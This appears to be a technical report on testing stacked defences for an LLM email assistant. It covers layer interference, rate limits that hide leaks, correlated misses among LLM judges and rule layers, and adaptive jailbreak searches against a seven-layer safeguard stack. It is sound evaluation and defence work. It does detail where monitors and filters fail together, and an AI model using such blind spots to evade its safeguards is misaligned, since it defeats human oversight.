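A software fault caused the clearest interference. Bhowmik combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next, with the memory store in the middle. The reranker was written to access the store directly, so it failed on every question when another defence was in between. Bhowmik noticed the fault because the program crashed, and repaired it before the reported runs. If the program had treated the error as approval, the full stack would have run without a working reranker and still produced plausible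 results.

An earlier version of the software failed open in a similar way. When a call to the model kept failing, the software recorded the turn as harmless or the memory as trusted. It now stops the run, and a separate check confirms that each defence returned exactly one verdict for every item it should have judged. An evaluator could use the same check to see whether the email assistant's judge was running in a test of the full stack.

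The study also shows how easily an evaluator can blame a defence for a drop in accuracy that has another cause. An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but a different model had answered the questions when the reranker was used. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points.

### Layers that hide a weakness from the test

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested which defences stop which attacks and found that one defence hid a weakness without fixing it. The study used four synthetic endpoints, which are small servers that receive requests as a real AI application would but contain no language model. Without defences, an endpoint repeats the prompt and reveals planted secrets.

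One endpoint had no defences. Another refused prompts that matched any of eight text patterns. A third had budget controls: a cap on the length of responses, a list of permitted models, and a rate limit of five requests per second from one internet address. The last had all of these, and it also required a login to see its tools and removed passwords and personal data from its responses. A scanner sent 17 kinds of attack to each endpoint and counted the signs of vulnerability:

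| Weakness | No defences | Refusal filter | Budget controls | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The endpoint with budget controls had no defence against leaking secrets, yet the scanner found no leaks. The scanner needed several requests to extract a secret, and the rate limit cut it off before the last one. An attacker who sent the same requests more slowly could have stayed under the limit. Maiorano warns that a company might later lift such a limit, perhaps for its heaviest users, and unknowingly bring the leak back.

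The rate limit also hid the endpoint's lack of defences against jailbreaks and leaks of the developer's instructions. The scanner counted no successful attacks of either kind. All the attacks came from the same address, so a burst of requests in one attack could cause the endpoint to reject the next.

The full stack has the same rate limit, so its zero for leaks of sensitive information doesn't show that removing passwords from responses works. Running the full stack without the rate limit would have tested that.

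A second experiment shows how large the distortion can be. Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts and counted how many each endpoint refused. At full speed, the budget-control endpoint and the full-stack endpoint each seemed to block 98% to 100%. When requests were slow enough to stay under the limit, the budget controls blocked none and the full stack blocked six. These figures cover only refusals, so they don't show whether the full stack would have removed secrets from the answers it gave.

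Maiorano then put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full stack's defences. The refusal rates didn't change, so the model's own training seemed to add nothing, though the test may have missed some of its effect. The refusal filter was still on and stopped some prompts before they reached the model, so the test couldn't show how many of those the model would have refused. The test also recognised refusals by a fixed phrase and may have missed some that were worded differently. In Bhowmik's study, which used a similar method with a list of phrases, 17 of the 52 hand-checked answers scored as failures were correct refusals.

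Ten repeats of the scan gave identical counts because the endpoints always respond in the same way, so the repeats don't show how much results would vary in a real application. The study shows that a rate limit can hide a leak, but not how often this happens in products.

### Protections that conflict in training

Training a model to withstand one kind of attack can undo its training against another. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained why a single model may not be able to resist two kinds of input perturbation at once.

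Suppose a classifier can rely on one strong clue or on a large number of weak ones. An attacker who can change every part of the input slightly can reverse all the weak clues, but can't change the strong one enough to matter. An attacker who can make one large change can reverse the strong clue, but can't affect enough of the weak ones. Relying on either kind of clue therefore leaves the classifier open to one of the attackers. For a simple mathematical task of this kind, Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can beat guessing on average across the two attacks:

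(error rate under many small changes + error rate under one large change) / 2 ≥ 50%

Defences interfere less severely on real images. In experiments, models trained against several kinds of perturbation usually made 5% to 10% more errors than models trained against just one. Combining two specialised classifiers isn't a reliable solution, because the combination may not resist either kind of perturbation.

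In one case the training also hid a weakness. A model that read handwritten digits appeared to resist three kinds of perturbation. The usual attacks choose which pixels to change by measuring how each one affects the model's error, but the training had made those measurements misleading for two of the three. Attacks that didn't use the measurements cut the model's accuracy to 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) added that Tramèr and Boneh hadn't mentioned repeating their attacks from new random starting points, so some of their models may have been weaker than reported.

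Conflicts also occur between protections with different purposes. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested three ways of proving that someone has copied a model or its training data. They combined each separately with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist perturbed inputs, and with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can influence the model. They trained more than 1,000 image classifiers and found that three of the six pairs conflicted.

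Watermarking and differential privacy work against each other. To watermark a model, the owner adds unusual examples with chosen labels to the training data, and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. Differential privacy is designed to prevent that kind of memorisation. Across three sets of images, adding it reduced the share of watermark examples that the model recognised from 97–99% to 12–36%.

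Adversarial training destroyed another ownership mark, radioactive data, which consists of faint changes to some training images. Those changes resemble the perturbations that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore, so the model kept almost no trace of them.

In the remaining conflict, the researchers expected adversarial training to damage the watermark, but the watermark survived and the model became less resistant to perturbations. Its accuracy on perturbed images fell from 69% to 51% on one set and from 82% to 65% on another. An evaluator who measured only the watermark would have missed the conflict. The researchers counted a fall of more than 10 points as a conflict, so a fall from 95% to 88% on the third set didn't qualify. A company has to decide for itself how large a loss it can accept.

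Szyller and Asokan also tried to fix the conflicts. Leaving the watermark examples out of the private training restored the watermark on two of the three datasets and raised recognition to 67% on the third. But they question whether a model trained this way still has its privacy guarantee.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) later proposed in *SoK* that many side effects arise because a defence changes how much a model memorises or how closely it fits its training data. For instance, adversarial training can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

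Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, used this research to design a rule that predicts conflicts without training a model. The rule predicts a conflict if a later defence suppresses something an earlier one relies on, as differential privacy does to a watermark, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. On 30 previously untested combinations, its balanced accuracy was 86%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on combinations that work and combinations that don't, so guessing scores 50%. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when developers apply both defences at the same stage, scored 36%. The new rule also scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier research, but the 86% is better evidence because the researchers had used earlier research to design the rule.

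Recent work supports the view that these conflicts exist. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) examined 11 software libraries for testing such defences and found none that could measure how a defence against one risk affects other risks. They built one that can, and have extended it to a language model with three billion parameters. They say that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these side effects.

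Most of the published figures come from small image classifiers, so they don't predict the size of any conflict in the email assistant's main model. But later training changes the whole model and can overwrite what earlier training achieved. So if the model's provider releases a version that is better at ignoring planted instructions, the company should also repeat its tests of harmful requests.

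### Testing layers alone, in pairs and together

The evaluator can look for interference by running the same malicious and legitimate emails through the system with no layers, with each layer alone, with each pair of layers, with the full stack, and with the full stack minus one layer at a time. For each run, the evaluator should record misses, false alarms, cost, delay and whether the user's task succeeded, because a layer can affect any of them.

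For *n* layers, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Each of the *n* layers can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. The email assistant's classifier, rule layer and judge form three pairs. Removing one layer from this stack leaves a pair, so the plan needs only eight versions, which is every possible combination. With four layers the plan also covers every combination, but with more layers it leaves some out:

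| Layers | Pairs | Versions in the plan | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 29 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 67 | 1,024 |

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 emails through each version, and each email takes 25 seconds and 34,000 tokens, like the invoice task. Testing the email assistant's eight versions one run at a time would take about 56 hours and 272 million tokens. Testing every combination of ten layers would take 296 days and 35 billion tokens, while the plan would take 19 days and 2.3 billion. Running tests in parallel saves time but not tokens. The cost of a full test is the number of combinations multiplied by the emails per version and the cost per email. For many companies, that will exceed the budget somewhere between four and ten layers.

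For larger stacks, Maiorano suggests fractional designs, which test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations and assume that interference among three or more layers is small. The design has to keep the effects of pairs separate from the effects of single layers. A Plackett–Burman design, which Maiorano also mentions, needs very few runs but mixes these effects, so it is a poor choice for finding interference.

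Order can matter when one layer changes what another reads. For example, if a tool decodes attachments, the company should test it both before and after the classifier. If two layers can only allow or block a request, and neither changes the content or depends on earlier requests, swapping them doesn't change which requests get through. It can still change the running cost, because the later layer handles fewer requests. Ten layers have about 3.6 million possible orders, but the evaluator can rule out many of them without testing each one. If running layer B straight after layer A causes a conflict, Duddu and colleagues discard every longer sequence in which B directly follows A.

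To separate interference from shared blind spots, the evaluator needs each layer's result on each email. Suppose the classifier alone fails to prevent 100 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, the judge alone also fails on 100, and 40 emails defeat both. If neither layer affects the other, the two together should miss those same 40. Suppose they actually miss 70:

extra misses = 70 observed − 40 missed by each layer alone = 30

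The 40 are shared blind spots, and the other 30 suggest interference. The logs might show that the classifier deleted the sentence the judge had treated as suspicious but left enough of the email to prompt the payment.

An LLM judge can also change its verdict between identical runs. The evaluator should run the judge alone a second time on the same emails, and test the stack with an added layer that does nothing. If either test produces about 30 extra misses, the classifier isn't the likely cause.

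Removing a layer from the full stack shows what it contributes there. If misses rise, the layer was helping, and if they fall, it was doing harm. If misses stay the same, the result is harder to interpret. The layer may never have acted, as with two of the defences in Bhowmik's study. Another layer may catch the same attacks, or a limit may have ended the runs before the layer had anything to check. Logging how often the layer ran and how often it blocked something helps to tell these cases apart.

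Tests of pairs can miss interference that needs three layers. Duddu and colleagues argue that checking pairs is enough, which may be reasonable for the training conflicts they studied but isn't always true of a stack. Suppose the email assistant's judge can read 20,000 tokens and a case takes up 19,600. Two other layers each add a 300-token note before the attachment. With only one note the text still fits, but with both it reaches 20,200 tokens, and the judge loses the last 200 tokens of the attachment. Every pair of layers therefore passes the test, but the full stack fails if the planted instruction is in those 200 tokens.

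## Estimating how often layers fail together

In the interference example, the classifier and the judge each missed 100 of 1,000 fraudulent emails. They missed 40 of the same emails, while the multiplication argument predicts only 10. To find the real figure for a stack, an evaluator has to run every layer on every malicious email, including those an earlier layer blocked, and count the emails that every layer misses.

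### The joint miss rate of two layers

For each email, let *A* be 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it catches it, and let *B* be the same for the judge. The averages of *A* and *B* are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The average of *A* × *B* is the joint miss rate, because the product is 1 only when both layers miss. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

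joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of *A* and *B*

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies this equation to two programs that monitor the same industrial plant, either of which can shut it down.

A covariance is hard to interpret alone because its possible size depends on the miss rates. Dividing it by the standard deviations of *A* and *B* gives the correlation coefficient φ (phi). A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

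joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If φ is 0, the layers fail independently and only the first term remains. They share more misses than chance would produce if φ is positive, and fewer if it is negative. If φ is 1, they miss exactly the same emails.

When both layers miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. Independence gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but a φ of 0.43 gives almost five times as much:

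0.10 × 0.10 + 0.43 × 0.09 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

The judge still misses only 10% of all malicious emails, but it misses about half of those the classifier missed. The 40 shared misses in the interference example give a φ of 0.33.

φ can reach 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, they can share at most 5%, and φ is then 0.46. The same value would mean only partial overlap between two layers that each miss 10%, so an evaluator who compares pairs should also report φ as a share of its maximum.

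The formula covers two layers, and the figures for pairs don't determine how often three fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 emails and every pair shares 10 misses. Then 10 emails get past all three layers if every pair shares the same 10 misses, but none do if each pair shares different ones.

### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers. The multiplication-equivalent layers of a stack are the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

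n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here *P_joint* is the joint miss rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, *g* is √(p₁p₂). The formula is the solution of gⁿ = P_joint, the equation for *n* independent layers that each miss a share *g*. In the example, *g* is 10%, and

n = ln(0.049) / ln(0.10) ≈ 1.3

The company pays for two layers and gets the protection of 1.3.

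Complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. Suppose a rule layer misses 50% of harmful actions and a judge misses 5%, all of them among the rule layer's misses. The rule layer then adds nothing, and the joint miss rate is 5%. But *g* is √(0.50 × 0.05), or about 16%, so the formula gives 1.6 layers. This is the lowest value the pair can have, and Yang calls it the floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

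The floor is 1 when the two layers' miss rates are equal and rises as the rates move apart. A result of 1.7 for this pair is only a fifth of the way from the floor to 2, the value for two independent layers. Evaluators should report the floor beside every result, because without it 1.7 might look close to independence.

The measure is also a poor guide to how much harm a stack stops. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks score 2 and let 25% through, while two layers that both miss the same 1% of attacks score 1 and let only 1% through.

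### One rule layer and four judges

Yang measured these quantities on 1,119 agent actions with known correct verdicts: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. Yang left the warning cases out of both error rates. The stack had one rule layer and four LLM judges, one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines.

The judges saw each proposed action but not its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that gave the answer away. When Yang tested an additional judge from DeepSeek on one set, it missed five of the 87 harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them. A company would give the answer away in the same way if it labelled its test emails "fake invoice" in a field the judge can read.

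A layer could also return "review", which passes the decision to a person. Yang scored every result twice. Lenient scoring counts a review as a catch, and strict scoring counts it as a miss because the layer itself didn't stop the action. The headline comparison uses lenient scoring:

| Pair | Missed alone | Predicted if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
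| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates gave a close estimate of how often the rule layer and the judge failed together, but for the two judges it gave about a fifth of the true rate. The two judges' φ is 0.43, the value in the worked example.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Under strict scoring, φ was between 0.33 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and between −0.03 and 0.05 for the rule layer with each judge. Any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rule layer and one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. The floors were all below 1.2, so unequal miss rates don't explain the gap.

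Adding more judges helped only a little. The four judges together were worth 1.65 layers. Under strict scoring, 19 harmful actions got past all four, while the rule layer paired with any single judge let through between 7 and 14. Under lenient scoring, the four judges let through 5, fewer than three of the four rule-and-judge pairs did, so the advantage of pairing the rule layer with a judge depends partly on what happens to actions sent for review.

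Using judges from different companies, a common suggestion for making their errors independent, made little difference here. Yang tested the DeepSeek judge on 431 of the harmful actions. Under strict scoring, each of its pairs with the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two judges from Anthropic. Its pair with the rule layer was worth 1.83.

### Why hard cases make separate layers fail together

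Judges from different companies might fail together because they share training data or methods, but they could also fail together without sharing anything. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs could form a very reliable system.

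Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this hope was unrealistic even for teams that never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input *x*. This measures how hard the input is. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

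joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction if failures are independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, because a tail on one coin makes it more likely that the 60% condition applies to both.

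The effect is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 malicious emails are easy and both layers always catch them. The other 200 are hard, and each layer misses half of them at random, without regard to the other. Each layer then misses 100 emails, or 10%. Together they miss a quarter of the hard ones:

200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 emails, or 5%

That is five times what we would expect if the layers failed independently, and it corresponds to a φ of 0.44, about what Yang found between judges. The emails themselves are the only common cause of failure for the two layers in this example.

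Experiments with software found the same kind of overlap. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 versions of a program. More than one version failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. In Knight and Leveson's data, systems of three programs that voted on the answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some of these systems were less reliable than the best single programs.

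Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs built by different methods, each with its own hard cases. The variance in the equation then becomes a covariance:

joint failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance can be zero or negative, so layers built by different methods can fail together less often than layers built by one method, and in theory less often than independent layers. In the email example, suppose the classifier and the judge each have 200 hard emails and miss half of them at random. The number of emails that get past both layers is 50 if the two sets of hard emails are the same, 10 if they share 40 emails (as expected by chance), and zero if they share none.

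This fits Yang's results, since a text pattern and a language model probably tend to fail on different actions. But the theory describes averages over many possible programs, so a company can't use it to work out how much two particular layers overlap. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence, and they currently see no way to justify assuming it is negative in a real system.

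Yang tried to estimate how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from hard cases. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many other layers missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty. When the score counted only the other two judges' misses, difficulty accounted for 54% of the extra joint misses under lenient scoring and 62% under strict scoring. When it also counted the rule layer's misses, the figures fell to 32% and 48%. The estimate depends on how difficulty is measured, so the share due to hard cases remains uncertain. The unexplained remainder doesn't prove that the judges share a flaw, because a better measure of difficulty might explain more of it.

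Yang also tested whether judges share a flaw that lets disguised commands fool them all in the same way. Encoded or indirect commands instead defeated two judges at once less often than other harmful actions did. This is weak evidence because the comparison rests on at most three joint misses for each pair of judges.

Measurements on another kind of safeguard also suggest that shared difficulty helps explain why layers fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which used attacks adapted to each safeguard, found a φ of 0.65 between two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Adjusting for shared difficulty reduced φ to 0.27, still the highest of the 15 pairs tested.

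### Why accuracy alone does not predict what a layer adds

A layer's own miss rate covers all harmful actions, but adding it to a stack helps only with those the other layers miss. Yang measured this contribution directly. There are four ways to choose three of the four judges, and under strict scoring these four panels missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 harmful actions, or 98 in total, counting an action once for each panel that missed it. Yang then added a layer to each panel and counted how many of the 98 misses it caught:

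| Added layer | Missed alone | Caught of the panels' 98 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

On their own, the rule layer and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate, but the rule layer caught nearly four times as many of the panels' misses. It also caught 17 of the 19 actions that all four judges had missed.

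The extra cloud rules are the clearest example of improving one layer without improving the stack. They cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but the stack missed exactly the same actions as before, because all four judges had already caught every harmful action in the cloud set that the new rules caught. A company that evaluated the rules by the layer's own score would have paid for rules that stopped no additional attacks.

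The new rules even made the layers look less independent. On the cloud actions, the rule layer and the GPT-5.5 judge fell from 1.96 to 1.71 multiplication-equivalent layers, though the number of joint misses hadn't changed. The rules had removed only misses that the judge didn't share, so the shared ones made up a larger part of the rule layer's remaining misses. A fall in this measure doesn't always mean a stack has become worse, and the evaluator should check the number of joint misses first.

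A high miss rate still limits how much a layer adds. The list of 50 patterns uses the same kind of mechanism as the main rule layer, but it caught too few harmful actions to add much. The main rule layer had a similar problem outside the areas its default rules were written for. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two sets that its developers had written, but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas outside those rules. If its errors are independent of a judge's, a layer with that miss rate still lets through about half of the harmful actions the judge misses.

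The rule layer also looked less independent on another team's collection of 558 risky commands. Every layer missed most of the commands, and the rule layer paired with a judge scored a little under halfway from the floor to full independence. Pairs of judges scored only between a tenth and a fifth of the way, so the rule layer was again the better layer to pair with a judge. But its near-perfect independence on the original actions may not carry over to harder ones. These results also don't cover an attacker who studies the layers and looks for actions that all of them miss, because nobody adapted the test actions to the layers.

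### When a layer asks for review

Yang's two ways of scoring "review" verdicts led to opposite conclusions five times, and each time lenient scoring favoured GPT-5.5, the judge that returned "review" most often. It did so on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges. Under lenient scoring, which counts "review" as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of these actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Under strict scoring it missed 9.8%, much like the others.

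The choice of whether to count "review" as a catch also changed how much GPT-5.5 appeared to add to the three Anthropic judges. It caught 21 of the actions they had missed, but its verdict on eight of those was "review", so it caught only 13 if nobody reads the review queue. Its tendency to answer "review" also made it look more independent of the other judges than it was, which made mixing vendors seem more useful.

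Neither score is right for every system. The email assistant could hold a payment until an employee decides, and the employee would catch some fraud and approve some. If a test with known fraudulent payments shows that employees stop 80% of them, the judge's effective number of misses is

8 + 47 × 0.20 ≈ 17 of 560, or about 3%

The evaluator should report both scores and then this middle figure. It can change as the review queue grows.

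### Recording which model answered

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 judged 50 of them. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal by Opus 5. In 36, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model used. Yang doesn't claim to know why the service switched models.

The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud set but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. Without the log, an evaluator comparing the two sets might have attributed a difference between the models to the actions.

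Before collecting the verdicts, Yang had planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most often, assuming that substitutions would be rare. This would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions and only 18 of the 87 in the cloud set, which tested the rules on unfamiliar work. Yang instead kept all the batches, disclosed the change of plan and reported the two versions separately. The finding that the rule layer's φ was close to zero held for both versions.

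Other results did depend on the version. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions under lenient scoring and blocked 4 of the 379 legitimate ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and blocked 76. Recording the version still leaves out conditions that may affect the results. In an earlier collection, the operator also recorded the model as Sonnet 4.6, but that model missed 38 harmful actions and blocked only 6 legitimate ones. The two collections differed in how they presented the actions and grouped them into batches. When Yang gave judges one action at a time instead of ten, about one in six verdicts changed for two judges and one in ten for the third.

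The gap between pairs of judges and pairs that combine a judge with the rule layer was more stable than the miss rates. With fixed versions of all three Anthropic judges, two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers under strict scoring, while the rule layer and a judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18. A company that changes its judge's model can therefore use earlier correlations as a rough guide to which layers to combine, but it needs to measure the miss rates again.

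For each verdict, the evaluator should save the model requested, the model that answered, the time, the exact prompt and the size of the batch. Recording only an alias such as "the latest version" isn't enough, because the provider can point it at another model during a test.

### What a few joint misses can show

Joint misses are rare in a good stack, so estimates of their rate are based on small counts. In the headline comparison, the rule layer and the judge both missed seven attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. This interval includes the 1.4% predicted if the layers fail independently, but also a rate almost twice as high.

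Yang also tested whether the data could rule out a meaningful link between the rule layer's errors and the judges'. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action when the rule layer also misses it, divided by the odds when the rule layer catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence. Yang required the data to confine the ratio to between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed after correction for running four tests. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5 under lenient scoring, the ratio could have been anywhere from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges whose misses were clearly related, so passing it was not evidence of independence. The study found no link between the rule layer's errors and the judges', but it did not rule one out.

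A count of zero is even easier to misread. On the 129 harmful actions in the set used to tune the rules, the rule layer and each judge never missed the same one. Suppose the true joint miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.3%

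Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. Here it gives 3/129, or 2.3%, so the result is consistent with anything from a perfect pair of layers to a pair that lets through one harmful action in 43.

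Finding no joint misses is also weak evidence of independence when one layer rarely fails. The rule layer missed eight of the 129 actions. A judge that missed 10% of actions, independently of the rule layer, would catch all eight 43% of the time. Some judges whose errors were correlated with the rule layer's would often catch all eight too.

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs 300 harmful cases with no joint misses for 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1%, and 3,000 for 0.1%. Confirming Dung and Mai's figure of one joint failure in ten billion by testing alone would take 30 billion cases. Higher confidence requires more trials. Littlewood and colleagues give about 4,600 failure-free trials for 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of that kind on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor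 in England.

These bounds apply only to independent cases like those in the test, so 300 emails made by changing the names in ten originals count for little more than ten. The rule layer's developers had already used Yang's 129 actions to tune the rules, so the 2.3% bound from those actions is likely to be too low for new ones.

Repairs cause a similar problem. Littlewood and colleagues advise treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the trials it passes after the repair, because a repair can introduce new faults. In one of Yang's sets, the developers had added a rule whenever an action revealed a gap, then kept that action in the set, so the rule layer's 6.1% miss rate on that set counts only the misses that remained after the repairs. If the email company finds a joint miss and fixes it, it needs to start the 300 cases again, with emails that nobody used to design the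 fix.

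## Attacking the assembled system

Running every layer on the same malicious emails shows how often an email gets past all of them, but only for those emails. A real attacker whose fraudulent invoice gets blocked can change it and send it again. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the particular defence it faces. Yang, whose test actions didn't adapt to the layers, advises choosing the layers and then measuring the assembled stack.

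Attacking each layer separately and combining the results takes less work than attacking the whole stack, but the combined figure can be wrong in either direction. An invoice that gets past the classifier may be one that the judge catches, so separate successes can make the stack look weaker than it is. Separate tests can also make it look stronger, because they leave out interference between layers and because an attack that failed against one layer by chance might have succeeded on another try.

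### Three meanings of "failing together"

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, first released in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about a stack, each of which needs its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each layer? | Attack each layer separately with the same list of goals, then compare which goals the attacks reached |
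| Do the layers fail on the same input? | Run every layer on the same attack inputs |
| What can an attacker achieve against the running stack? | Attack the whole stack with every layer switched on |

They answered all three for a stack of seven layers. The layers protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the attacker's goals were 100 harmful requests that the models should refuse. One attack was an automated search that typically tried 720 prompts for each request. In the other, a language model revised its own prompts after reading the replies, and it tried only 24. The researchers ran each attack three times. These were the results on Vicuna when each layer worked alone:

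| Layer | What it does | Search attack succeeded | Attacker model succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
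| Middle probe | Reads the internal activity halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds text that makes the model readier to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters several copies of the request and follows the majority of the answers | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer as safe or unsafe | 3% | 19% | 26% |

All the attacks were single messages meant to get a forbidden answer. The study's methods carry over to the email assistant, but its rates don't, because it didn't test planted instructions or agents that act.

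### Reaching the same goals past different layers

For each pair of layers, the researchers compared the requests on which the search attack had succeeded. In pairs without the guard model, the correlation (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that these layers share weaknesses.

The researchers then compared runs of the same attack with no defence. Pairs of these runs had an average φ of 0.62. The attack tends to succeed on the same requests whatever the defence, because some requests are easier to get the model to answer. The two probes, the most correlated pair of layers, had a φ only 0.026 above this baseline, and the baseline varied by 0.094 depending on the two runs chosen. The probes' high φ is therefore not evidence that they share a weakness specific to probes. The layers still don't fail independently, but the study can't show that any particular pairing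 causes the correlation.

An evaluator who wants to compare pairs of layers this way should first attack the system several times with every layer off, because two runs may not be enough. On Llama 2, the first two undefended runs gave a baseline of 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. With a third run, the average fell to 0.30 and eight pairs exceeded it, but the baseline was too unstable to support any conclusion. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests on that model, so a few requests changing outcome between runs could change φ a lot.

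### Failing on the same prompt

To see whether layers fail on the same input, the researchers ran every layer on all 800 final prompts from their searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed everything to Vicuna, so their identical results were Vicuna's own and not evidence that the two layers share weaknesses.

An evaluator can detect this problem by running the undefended model on the same prompts. A layer whose results match the undefended model's isn't protecting anything, however many prompts it blocks. On Llama 2, a company that counted blocked attacks would have chosen the middle probe over the token-anomaly filter, which was the better defence. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so its successes and failures still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the undefended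 model. The filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked, so its φ with the undefended model was 0.52.

The email assistant's evaluator can apply the same check by sending every test email through a version of the assistant with no defence layers. If the main model ignores a planted instruction in that version, the evaluator doesn't count blocking it as a success for the classifier.

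### Attacking the running stack

Finally, the researchers turned the search attack on the assembled stack. They compared the result with a prediction from the separate attacks, which was the share of requests on which the attack had beaten every layer one at a time. This prediction already allows for shared failures. Multiplying the six weaker layers' rates as if they were independent would give about 14%, far below the figures here:

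| Model and stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard | 1% | 6% | 5% |

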